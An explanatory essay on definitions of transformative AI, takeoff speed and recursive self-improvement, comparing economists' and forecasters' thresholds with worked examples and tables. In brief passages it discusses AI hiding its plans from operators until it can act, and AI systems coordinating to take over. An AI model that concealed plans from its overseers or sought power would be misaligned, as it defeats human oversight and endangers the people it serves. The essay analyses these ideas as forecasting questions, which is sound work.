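Ten years of 30% growth would make the world economy almost 14 times as large, while 5% productivity growth over the same period would raise output by about 63% for the same labour and capital. An economy could therefore pass the productivity test for decades without coming near explosive growth. In a growth model published by RAND, for example, AI agents that can replace workers and copy themselves add an average of 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth, compared with AI that only assists workers. RAND treats such agents as a possible form of AGI, so on these figures even AGI would not be transformative by Davidson's threshold.

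Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have used different tests in different papers. Their 2024 draft listed dozens of indicators, from wages to energy prices, and noted that no single point on any of them need mark a sharp boundary. The 2025 paper has a numerical threshold. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, written for a volume of conference papers, instead describes transformative AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. This means millions of systems at least as good as the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field and 10 to 100 times faster. This test of ability is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. The conference was meant to study, among other questions, whether such a system would also triple productivity growth, so a definition that assumed the answer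 would not have been useful there.

### Three hard cases

The Industrial Revolution itself fails most of the growth tests. In the historical data that Davidson uses, world growth first exceeded 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. That tenfold increase took five centuries, and growth never came close to 30%. Growth was not dramatically faster in Britain, where the revolution began. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output grew by about 0.7% a year in the early 18th century and about 2% a year between 1801 and 1831. The productivity test gives a confusing result, because productivity growth before 1760 was so close to zero that even a small rise was a large multiple of it.

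Ordinary growth in the 20th century was much faster than growth during the Industrial Revolution. By the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, world output more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, more than it grew in the eighty years from 1760 to 1840. If total growth were the measure, the computer age would already rank above the Industrial Revolution. Historians single out the Industrial Revolution because it began growth that sustained itself, whereas earlier bursts had died out, a difference nobody could have seen in the figures for 1800.

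The 30% threshold is better understood as the next tenfold rise in the world's growth rate, which took thousands of years to go from 0.03% to 0.3% and about five hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. Whether to expect that rise is a separate question. In a survey of economists that Davidson cites, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Even so, they could expect AI to meet the productivity test.

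AI that ended civilisation is harder to classify with these tests. It would clearly meet Karnofsky's short definition, which does not require the transition to be good, and it would be radically transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense. But output would collapse, so it would meet neither Davidson's threshold nor the productivity test. It might meet Cotra's test, if the same AI could have sped up growth had people used it commercially. If civilisation survived a disaster, the recovery could misleadingly pass the 30% growth threshold. For example, if output halved in one year and grew by 50% in the next, growth would exceed 30% even though the economy was still a quarter smaller than before. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) excludes this case by requiring output to exceed 130% of its maximum in all previous years. This makes sense for studying growth, but a strategist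 concerned with catastrophe needs a term that also covers the collapse.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data center construction had raised US output by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Because the extra spending began in mid-2024, the 0.3% increase in the level of output comes to less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year. The effect is so small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. Spending on data centers and their computers had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but imports made up about 1 percentage point of that.

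A test of world growth should include those imports, since they add to output in the countries that make the chips. The American economy is about a quarter of the world's, so the whole 1.3% comes to only about 0.3% of world output before any knock-on effects. Spending on data centers is also a poor guide to whether AI is transformative, because a country could get the same boost from building anything else on that scale, and Furman left out any productivity gains from the finished data centers. He sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large".

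The evidence on productivity points the same way. US productivity growth has risen from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, according to an August 2026 paper by the economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026). Even if AI had caused the entire increase, growth would be about one and a half times its former rate, well short of three times. AI probably did not start the increase, because it began when investment in AI was still small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also finds that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far.

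AI in 2026 is therefore not transformative by any threshold for actual growth. Cotra's test is harder to apply because most firms use AI lightly or not at all, as Carollo and colleagues also found. Today's growth therefore does not show what would happen if firms used AI wherever it was profitable. Today's AI could well be transformative at the lowest of the three levels. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the AI of several years ago could already have narrowly transformative effects, through surveillance or autonomous weapons, if people used it more widely.

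### Objections to defining AI by its effects

One objection to the term is that people can apply it only in hindsight. The research part of Karnofsky's longer definition, for example, depends on what later generations give credit for. A regulator who waited for this evidence would act only after the transition they wanted to prepare for. The usual reply is that the term was meant for setting priorities. A funder can ask how likely a vast change is without being able to recognise the day it starts, just as people plan for recessions that economists date only later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest watching for early signs in interest rates and share prices, which reflect what investors expect. The reply is good enough for a funder, but a law needs a condition that officials can check in advance. Adding the word "potential" to the definition doesn't provide one, because potential is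 as hard to verify as a forecast.

People who use the term may also credit AI with changes that have many causes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear evidence that a single technology had ever produced a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which seems to have come from a cluster of technologies and perhaps social conditions. If growth rose tenfold while software remained the same share of the economy, software might have been essential to the acceleration, but so might energy, robots and new institutions. It is unclear whether the software would then count as transformative AI.

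There are two answers to this. First, AI may itself be a cluster, since one set of methods produces language models, computer vision and robot control. Second, attribution gets easier as the effect grows. An extra 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth could come from many sources, including the wave of new businesses after the pandemic that EIG mentions. Growth of 30% a year in the near future would be difficult to explain without AI. Attribution is therefore a minor problem for Davidson's threshold and a more serious one for the productivity test, which can be met by a change small enough to have other explanations.

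The most damaging objection for strategists is that the moment that matters could come years before output accelerates. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls this moment the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Speeding up growth across the whole economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, and it requires AI cheap enough to do millions of jobs. Gaining political power might require only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Governments in a cold war could also keep their best AI to themselves, so that it affected the balance of power but not the market.

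Kokotajlo offers European colonial expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution started around 1760, and world growth did not pick up strongly until about 1850. Anyone relying on world output to detect the change in the balance of power would have noticed it more than a century too late.

A commenter on the post replied that population figures suggest growth was already speeding up by 1700, and that data for individual countries would be a better guide than world totals. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is the better measure, but thought that most of his argument survived. He is right, since a secret or very expensive system would not show up in national output either. The historical analogy is weaker. Ships and guns helped Europeans conquer other continents, while steam power and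 factories later drove growth, so the example does not show how long a single technology takes to affect first politics and then the economy. Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily. He also allows that the point of no return might come after growth accelerates.

Economists have their own reasons to expect a lag. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on the "productivity J-curve", in which measured gains appear late because firms first have to spend heavily on reorganising their work and the statistics leave out much of this investment. Some gains may never appear in the statistics. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, argue that output figures omit free digital goods and improvements in personalised services.

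Cotra's definition assumes that people use AI wherever it is profitable, which removes the delay caused by slow adoption. Kokotajlo considers it much better than a definition that requires the world economy to double in a year. But Cotra's definition is still based on usefulness to the economy, so an AI system that was brilliant at persuasion and mediocre at everything else could change who governs a country without meeting it.

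### PASTA

Karnofsky later tried to fix some of these problems by naming a specific ability, *PASTA* (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines it as AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. This resembles the research part of his 2016 definition, but drops the requirement that the resulting technology become known as the main driver of a historic transition. People could therefore in principle recognise PASTA by observing what AI does in research, years before historians or statistical agencies could judge whether it had driven such a transition.

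The argument that PASTA would be transformative comes from the economics of growth. Davidson explains that for most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI that could do research would restore the loop, because higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

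Whether it would do so quickly is uncertain, and the definition does not specify how large the speed-up has to be. A scientist from 1900 might think that computers had already automated most of science, since they do the calculations, draw the charts and run the simulations. The share left to people could shrink from 10% to 1% over many years with no sudden change in growth. Karnofsky thinks that enough automation would make progress dramatically faster than ever before, though he accepts that this is neither self-evident nor tightly proven. Benjamin Jones, an economist whose chapter Agrawal and colleagues also summarise, gives a reason for doubt: even with unlimited machine intelligence, progress would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt the results.

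How much this matters depends on what "all of the human activities" includes. If it covers only thinking, a system could qualify as PASTA but spend most of its time waiting for laboratory results. If it also covers running experiments, PASTA needs capable robots and would probably arrive later, but its effects would follow sooner after it arrived. Under either reading, PASTA leaves out some routes in Karnofsky's original definition. AI that did most of the world's jobs but no original research would not be PASTA, and neither would a surveillance system that kept a dictatorship in power for centuries.

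## Takeoff

*Takeoff* refers to how quickly AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, or how quickly its effects on the world accelerate. AI could improve much faster than people can build factories or pass laws, so Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, separate "capabilities takeoff speed" from "impact takeoff speed". People who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff often don't make this distinction. Some are arguing about whether one project will outrun the others or whether progress will break with its past trend, rather than about speed.

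### The main definitions

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines takeoff by how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to *strong superintelligence*, which means intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists the categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries), which leaves a gap for takeoffs that last a few weeks. Bostrom thought that a slow takeoff would give governments time to react, while in a fast one people would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand. Applying this definition requires deciding when AI reached human level, which raises the same disputes as defining AGI.

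The best-known debate about takeoff was mainly about whether a single AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson argued over this in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one system could improve itself until nobody else could control it, a scenario known as "foom". Hanson replied that people share ideas about AI, so no project would get far ahead of everyone else combined. He still thought progress could be fast, and argued that AI could make the world economy double within months. Hanson expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. But the case for gradual progress doesn't depend on uploads,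 and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took it up ten years later.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across many actors. By his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far outside modern experience. If output never doubles within a year, the test is not useful, and people sometimes call that case "no takeoff".

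AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found candidates only before 3000 BC. A fast takeoff would therefore have almost no precedent, although estimates of output that long ago are little more than guesses.

Christiano considers slow takeoff more likely because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself. He expects that before anyone trains AI that can transform the world, someone will train a cruder model that changes it a little less. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he applies the same reasoning to the idea that self-improvement will cause a jump, arguing that the cruder AI will also improve itself, but more slowly.

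The usual counterexample to gradual takeoff is human evolution. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, but only humans travel to the Moon. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this the most popular of MIRI's arguments for a sudden jump. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their usefulness in building technology, whereas developers select AI for exactly that. Yudkowsky replies that small differences in ability can have very different effects. An AI that can hide 95% of its plans from its operators has reason to wait, but one that can hide all of them has reason to act, even if only a few hours of development separate the two. The main disagreement is over how smoothly effects increase with ability, and a single case from evolution is weak evidence either way. Christiano himself gives fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

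Davidson's 2023 definition covers an earlier stretch of AI development than Bostrom's. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could do 100% of them. "Could" refers to capability, whether or not any company has put the AI to work. How long this takes depends partly on how much more *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) developers need to train the second AI than the first. As Alexander explains, Davidson's estimates run from ten times to a billion times as much, with most weight around 10,000 times. They also allow for AI that speeds up its own development, which is covered in the next section.

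The result was a median of about three years, with a 25% chance of less than one year and an 80% chance of less than ten. When Davidson counted only tasks in AI research and development, the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years fell from about 50% to about 30%. He expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so by the time it can do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, it will already be doing more than 20% of the research. The forecast therefore depends on which tasks are counted, even when expectations about AI stay the same. Once AI can do everything that human professionals can, Davidson expects it to reach superintelligence within 1 to 12 months. That would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, although Davidson requires only that a superintelligence surpass human professionals very significantly.

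Tobias Baumann, who studies risks from advanced AI, avoids thresholds such as "human level" because AI will probably surpass people in some areas long before others. He measures takeoff by how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises. He also allows for measuring time by economic growth or social change instead of by the calendar.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures a departure from the past trend by how many years progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same improvement. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, built on this to define takeoff as continuous if powerful AI arrives roughly as people would have expected from past progress. Whether a takeoff counts as continuous then depends on which period they extrapolate from, since someone who projected the 18th century forward would have badly underestimated the 19th.

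Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, these fields will make in each calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. On the classic fast view, the figure soon reaches centuries. On the slow view, AI has to automate physical production before progress accelerates, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many people who doubt that AI threatens human survival expect only a modest speed-up, or none.

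### An invented example

Suppose AI goes from human level to strong superintelligence in five days. The new system can design almost anything, but people still have to build the factories, and regulators have to approve the products. World output, which had been growing by 3% a year, grows by 20% a year for four years and then doubles in the fifth.

This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition, because it took five days. It is slow by Christiano's, because output doubles over four years of 20% growth (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07) before it first doubles in a single year. To apply the other definitions, we also assume that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks three years before it reaches human level, that the five days bring as much improvement as thirty years of earlier progress, and that AI runs all economic activity above the old 3% trend.

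| Definition | What happens in the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Five days from human level to strong superintelligence | Fast |
| Christiano | Output grows by 107% over four years before it first doubles in one | Slow |
| Davidson | Three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Equal to his median |
| Baumann | AI's share of output goes from almost nothing to about 72% in five years | Gradual |
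| Grace and Barnett | Thirty years of progress in ability within five days; about six years of economic growth in the first year | A jump in ability, but only a bend in output |
| Yudkowsky and Hanson | Depends on how close the rivals are | Open |

Davidson's three years end before Bostrom's five days begin, so the two definitions cover different periods. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether one project would outrun the others. In a five-day takeoff, a rival two weeks behind would still be below human level when the leader reached superintelligence. But if both projects used the same published method on the same day, neither would outrun the other.

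Christiano's test can mislead as a measure of speed. If growth in the first four years of the example were 18% a year instead of 20%, output would rise by only 94% before the one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast even though the economy had grown more slowly. The test makes sense as a measure of warning, because it shows how much the world changes before the most extreme growth begins.

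*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes the opposite mismatch, in which AI improves gradually but has little effect on the economy until it is close to transformative. Economic output might then double in one year without having doubled over the previous four. A reply to the post calculates when this would happen if AI were a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output was AI output plus human output. If AI output tripled every year, the first one-year doubling would come as AI went from matching human output to producing three times as much. If human output grew 3% a year, total output would already have more than doubled over the preceding four years, so takeoff would be slow. But if AI output grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced about 12% as much as people. Total output would have grown by 26% in the four years before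 that, so takeoff would be fast.

### Why a "slow" takeoff can be faster

Raymond Arnold, a writer on the forum LessWrong, long assumed that a "slow takeoff" meant one that took more calendar time. He later concluded that many people used the phrase for smooth progress, which could easily be quicker. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, he argues that the phrase will give policymakers who are new to AI the false impression that they have plenty of time.

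Two imaginary worlds that both reach superintelligence in 2040 illustrate the puzzle. In the "slow" world, AI begins to transform the economy in 2034, and life becomes less familiar each year. In the "fast" world, little happens until 2040, when a breakthrough transforms the world within weeks. At every date before the breakthrough, AI has had a larger effect in the slow world. Alexander makes the same point by overlaying the two curves.

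This comparison holds the date of superintelligence fixed. Yudkowsky objects that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so their curve should start slightly earlier and peak later. If he is right, "slow" takeoff does mean more calendar time in practice. Arnold tentatively doubts this because early AI in a smooth takeoff would already be helping to build better AI, so the whole process might finish sooner. Which of them is right depends on how much early AI speeds up research.

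Arnold would replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or with "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history. He would also accept "continuous" and "discontinuous" but thinks they have too many syllables to catch on. His readers' suggestions included "long" and "short", "predictable" and "unpredictable", and "economic" and "atomic". One reader complained that "smooth" and "soft" still sound as if ordinary people would have time to adjust. Another recalled a description of Christiano's slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution at a hundred times the speed. If that revolution lasted 150 years, the takeoff would last a year and a half, though someone else thought Christiano had more like five to ten years in mind.

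A more useful suggestion from the same discussion is to replace the pairs of opposites with a starting point, an end point and a length. "Slow" meant more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others. Davidson's definition already specifies all three, and a phrase such as "a months-long takeoff" is almost as short as the one it replaces. The length doesn't show whether takeoff is smooth, so writers who care about that still have to mention it separately.

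### Speed, continuity, concentration and start date

Four questions about takeoff need separate answers: how long it lasts, whether progress is smooth, how many projects share the lead, and when it begins. The answers tend to be correlated, but none of them determines any of the others.

Smooth progress can still be quick. One of Arnold's readers imagined that the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³ operations to train and superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Developers who steadily trained larger models could go from the first to the second in about a year. Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but still steep. Progress could also jump and then stall. A single insight could raise AI to human level overnight, after which a shortage of chips might hold it there for twenty years.

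The speed and smoothness of a takeoff do not determine whether one project comes to dominate. Hanson expected very rapid growth with no dominant project. A government that controlled all the advanced chips, on the other hand, could pull ahead gradually over decades. If each step in a smooth progression cost ten times as much as the last, the richest developer might eventually be the only one able to continue. A sudden discovery would give its inventors little lead if they published it and everyone used it the next day.

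The start date is separate from the takeoff's length, its smoothness and the number of leading projects. A two-year takeoff could begin in 2027 or in 2060, and in either case it could be smooth or abrupt, with one leading project or ten. The reader who imagined the training runs also expects superintelligence before 2029, after a short, smooth takeoff. Someone who made the same forecast in 2000 would have been predicting a short takeoff with a distant start.

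Writers disagree about how a takeoff's start date relates to its speed. Cotra thinks that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect a later start. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if it starts soon. The two claims are compatible. Obstacles such as scarce data could delay the start and also slow everything that follows, which supports Cotra. But if people deliberately postponed a takeoff that was already possible, computing power would grow in the meantime. Daniel Kokotajlo made this point in an interview about a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). If the agreement collapsed, developers might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before and would move even faster. His group therefore proposes that, if the deal breaks down,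 the countries destroy any data centers built after it was made.

Each quantity matters for different decisions. Duration determines how much time people have to correct mistakes. Kokotajlo expects that developers will need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to examine what went wrong and perhaps restart some training runs. A takeoff of a few months leaves no time for that. For a government, the most useful interval may start later than Bostrom's or Davidson's. One of Arnold's readers measures from when senior officials realise what is coming to when AI systems could take over if they worked together, because unusual government action is most likely in that period.

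Continuity affects how much warning people get. If weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, developers can learn from small accidents, and officials can wait for evidence before they act. If abilities appear suddenly, safety rules have to be in place before anyone sees the problem. Even progress without jumps can speed up at times nobody predicted.

The number of leading projects affects whom a government has to regulate and whether a treaty is feasible. That number and the speed of takeoff also affect how much a lead matters. Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo, points out in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a two-month lead matters far more in a fast takeoff, because AI changes enormously in that time. The section on decisive strategic advantage considers what the leader could do with such a lead.

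The start date determines when people's preparations have to be ready, but how much they need to do in advance depends on how much they can leave until takeoff is under way. *Short timelines* argues that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so an earlier start may be worth accepting in exchange for a longer takeoff. This is plausible for research that needs advanced AI to study. It is a gamble for anyone who does not know how long takeoff will last, because they would be accepting a certain loss of preparation time for a longer takeoff that might not happen.

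Some people plan only for a fast takeoff because it is the most dangerous case. The Global Priorities Project thinks this may be reasonable for technical safety research, since early work matters most if there is no time to do more later. But it thinks this is a mistake in strategy, because strategic choices can change how fast takeoff is. For example, publicising the power of self-improving AI might encourage someone to build it.

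### Had takeoff begun by late 2026?

How fast takeoff is under Bostrom's definition depends on whether and when AI reached human level. If it did so with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, takeoff can no longer be fast, because three months had passed by early December without strong superintelligence. If Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI, as Dean Ball argued, takeoff has lasted about a year. But if AI is still short of human level, takeoff has not started and could still take only days. Cotra warns that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a milder version of it, which makes the takeoff that follows look longer.

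World output is still growing at about 3% a year, so Christiano's test shows no sign of takeoff. Short timelines leave little time for a slow takeoff as he defines it. If output were to double in the year starting in December 2030, a slow takeoff would require the preceding four-year doubling to be starting now. Someone who expects superintelligence to transform the economy by then should probably predict a fast takeoff, even if AI itself improves quite steadily.

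Takeoff may well have begun by Davidson's definition. Nobody has measured what share of the world's cognitive tasks AI could readily do, but estimates exist for AI research. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasting group, cites a private estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI makes research labour 1.7 times as productive. AI would produce that speed-up if it did about 41% of the work instantly, well over Davidson's 20%. The comparison is rough, because AI may save time by helping people with many tasks without being able to do any of them alone.

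AI's share of the economy is still tiny. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined revenue of over $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. That is less than 0.2% of world output, and much of it pays for tools that people direct, not for autonomous systems. Revenue leaves out what AI adds to customers' own output, but AI's share would be large only if Baumann's measure left out an enormous amount of activity. AI's share is growing very fast, though. Over several months, Anthropic's revenue rose at a rate that would have multiplied it 85 times in a year.

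By the middle of 2026, no project had pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. The AI Futures Project estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. A seven-month lead would be overwhelming if takeoff lasted five days, but modest if it lasted three years.

AI progress is clearly faster than its earlier trend. Wiblin cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests and has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than in the two years before. By July 2026, this had put AI about two to four years ahead of the old trend. Over the same period, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate went from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. This is more a change of pace than a jump, and other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration. Barnett's test again depends on the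 choice of trend, since progress in 2026 would surprise someone extrapolating from 2023 more than someone extrapolating from 2025.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed current model of takeoff. It published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 and then built a model that estimates both when AI will reach certain milestones and how quickly it will go from one to the next. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines five:

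- Automated Coder: AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a project to build AGI.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: AI that can fully automate AI research, with judgment about experiments as good as the top human researcher's.
- Superintelligent AI Researcher: AI that is further ahead of the project's top researcher than that person is of the median researcher, by a factor of two.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): AI that matches the best people in each field, one of the strictest standards for AGI.
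- Artificial superintelligence: AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the model's first stage, AI automates coding. In the second, it acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until human researchers are no longer needed. In the third, AI improves itself, and the simulated outcomes range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades until developers get more computing power.

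People measure takeoff from different milestones even when they discuss this one model. Lifland usually counts from the Automated Coder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts from the Superhuman AI Researcher and treats everything before it as part of "timelines". Rodriguez and Cox use "takeoff" to mean the full automation of AI research, which makes it an event with a date. Kokotajlo's median date for that event is the end of 2028.

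By any of these definitions, takeoff had not begun when the project last updated the model in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts a company as having the Automated Coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the mid-2026 update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers at AI companies code about twice as fast, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times.

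On these figures, the Automated Coder would arrive in about 21 months, or in the spring of 2028. A speed-up of 2 means that AI adds the equivalent of the engineers' normal pace, and a speed-up of 20 means that it adds 19 times that pace. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, and Kokotajlo's estimate is five months per doubling. But estimates of the present speed-up vary widely. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4, while a study by METR, a group that tests AI models, found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months.

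The project adopted this method because its original one was too sensitive to a single assumption. The original method estimated the date of the Automated Coder from the length of task that AI can complete. METR found that changing the assumption about whether each doubling of that length is easier than the last could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The updated model combines task length with coding speed-up and revenue, and all three give similar dates. Kokotajlo takes some encouragement from this agreement, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

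The length of takeoff is even less certain. Lifland gives a median of two years from Automated Coder to superintelligence, but a 20% chance of more than ten. Subtracting one median date from another does not give the median length of takeoff. His median dates for Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 15 months, because both forecasts include a small chance of very long delays. In mid-2026 the project made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model, after accounting for the fact that developers have to train a new model before they can benefit from better software. It also clarified that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not allow for governments slowing it down.

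The project's superintelligence only has to be well ahead of the best individual humans, whereas Bostrom's strong superintelligence has to be vastly ahead of humanity as a whole. A takeoff could therefore be complete in the AI Futures Model but still under way by Bostrom's definition.

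## Intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement

*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) means that AI improves AI, and the improved AI makes further improvements. If this keeps accelerating progress, the result is an *intelligence explosion*. Both terms describe a mechanism, whereas takeoff is the course of events that the mechanism might produce. AI could do most AI research without causing a fast takeoff if every advance were much harder than the last. A fast takeoff could also come from one brilliant human idea, or from a government buying a hundred times as many chips.

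According to Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one both assume a feedback loop. They disagree about whether AI that improves its own software is enough, or whether AI must also automate physical work such as making chips.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than any human "could design even better machines", so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. That conclusion needs another premise about how quickly each generation of machines can design the next. If each generation took twice as long to design as the one before, even though the designers kept getting better, machines would improve forever, but more and more slowly.

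In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed filling the gap with the premise that greater intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, Chalmers pointed out that Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have designed a computer.

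### Three claims with one name

People use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three different claims. The weakest is that AI helps with AI research. A stronger one is that AI does nearly all of it. The strongest is that progress therefore accelerates, and that for a time nothing limits the acceleration.

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added that "we are not there yet". This definition requires AI to do nearly all the research, but it doesn't require progress to accelerate, since a system might design its successor alone and take ten years to do it. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI wrote that it could already see "early signs" of RSI. The two companies may have been describing different things. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,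 avoided the ambiguity with the phrase "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, treated self-improvement as a matter of degree in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). AI research consists of many tasks, which developers automate gradually using many separate AI services. Self-improvement need not involve a single agent rewriting itself or begin on a particular day. The research group Epoch AI has similarly divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5.

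Drexler's point also bears on what "self" means in "recursive self-improvement", a question Salvaggio (2026) asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The Decoder covered a case in which OpenAI's staff gave GPT-5.6 Sol the task of carrying out the final stage of training for Luna, a smaller model in the same family. AI contributed to AI development in this case, but neither model improved itself.

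Even if automation is a matter of degree, automating the last few tasks speeds up research far more than automating the first few. If AI does 90% of a research project almost instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes only ten times as fast. At 99%, it goes a hundred times as fast. A company that has automated 90% of its research may therefore still be far from an intelligence explosion.

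### A model of the feedback loop

Whether progress accelerates once AI does all the research depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. A simple model makes this exact. Let *S* be the level of software, meaning how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be all the research done so far. Then:

*S* = *R*^*r*, and d*R*/d*t* = *S*

The first equation means that every doubling of total research doubles the software level *r* times. The second means that better software does research proportionally faster.

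Each doubling of *S* needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but AI now does research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long. If *r* is 2, it needs 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes the same time, so software improves at a constant percentage rate.

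| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time to improve about 1,000-fold, if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

When *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. If *r* = 2 and the first doubling takes one year, software would become infinitely good after about 3.4 years. No real system can do that, so the model must become inaccurate before then.

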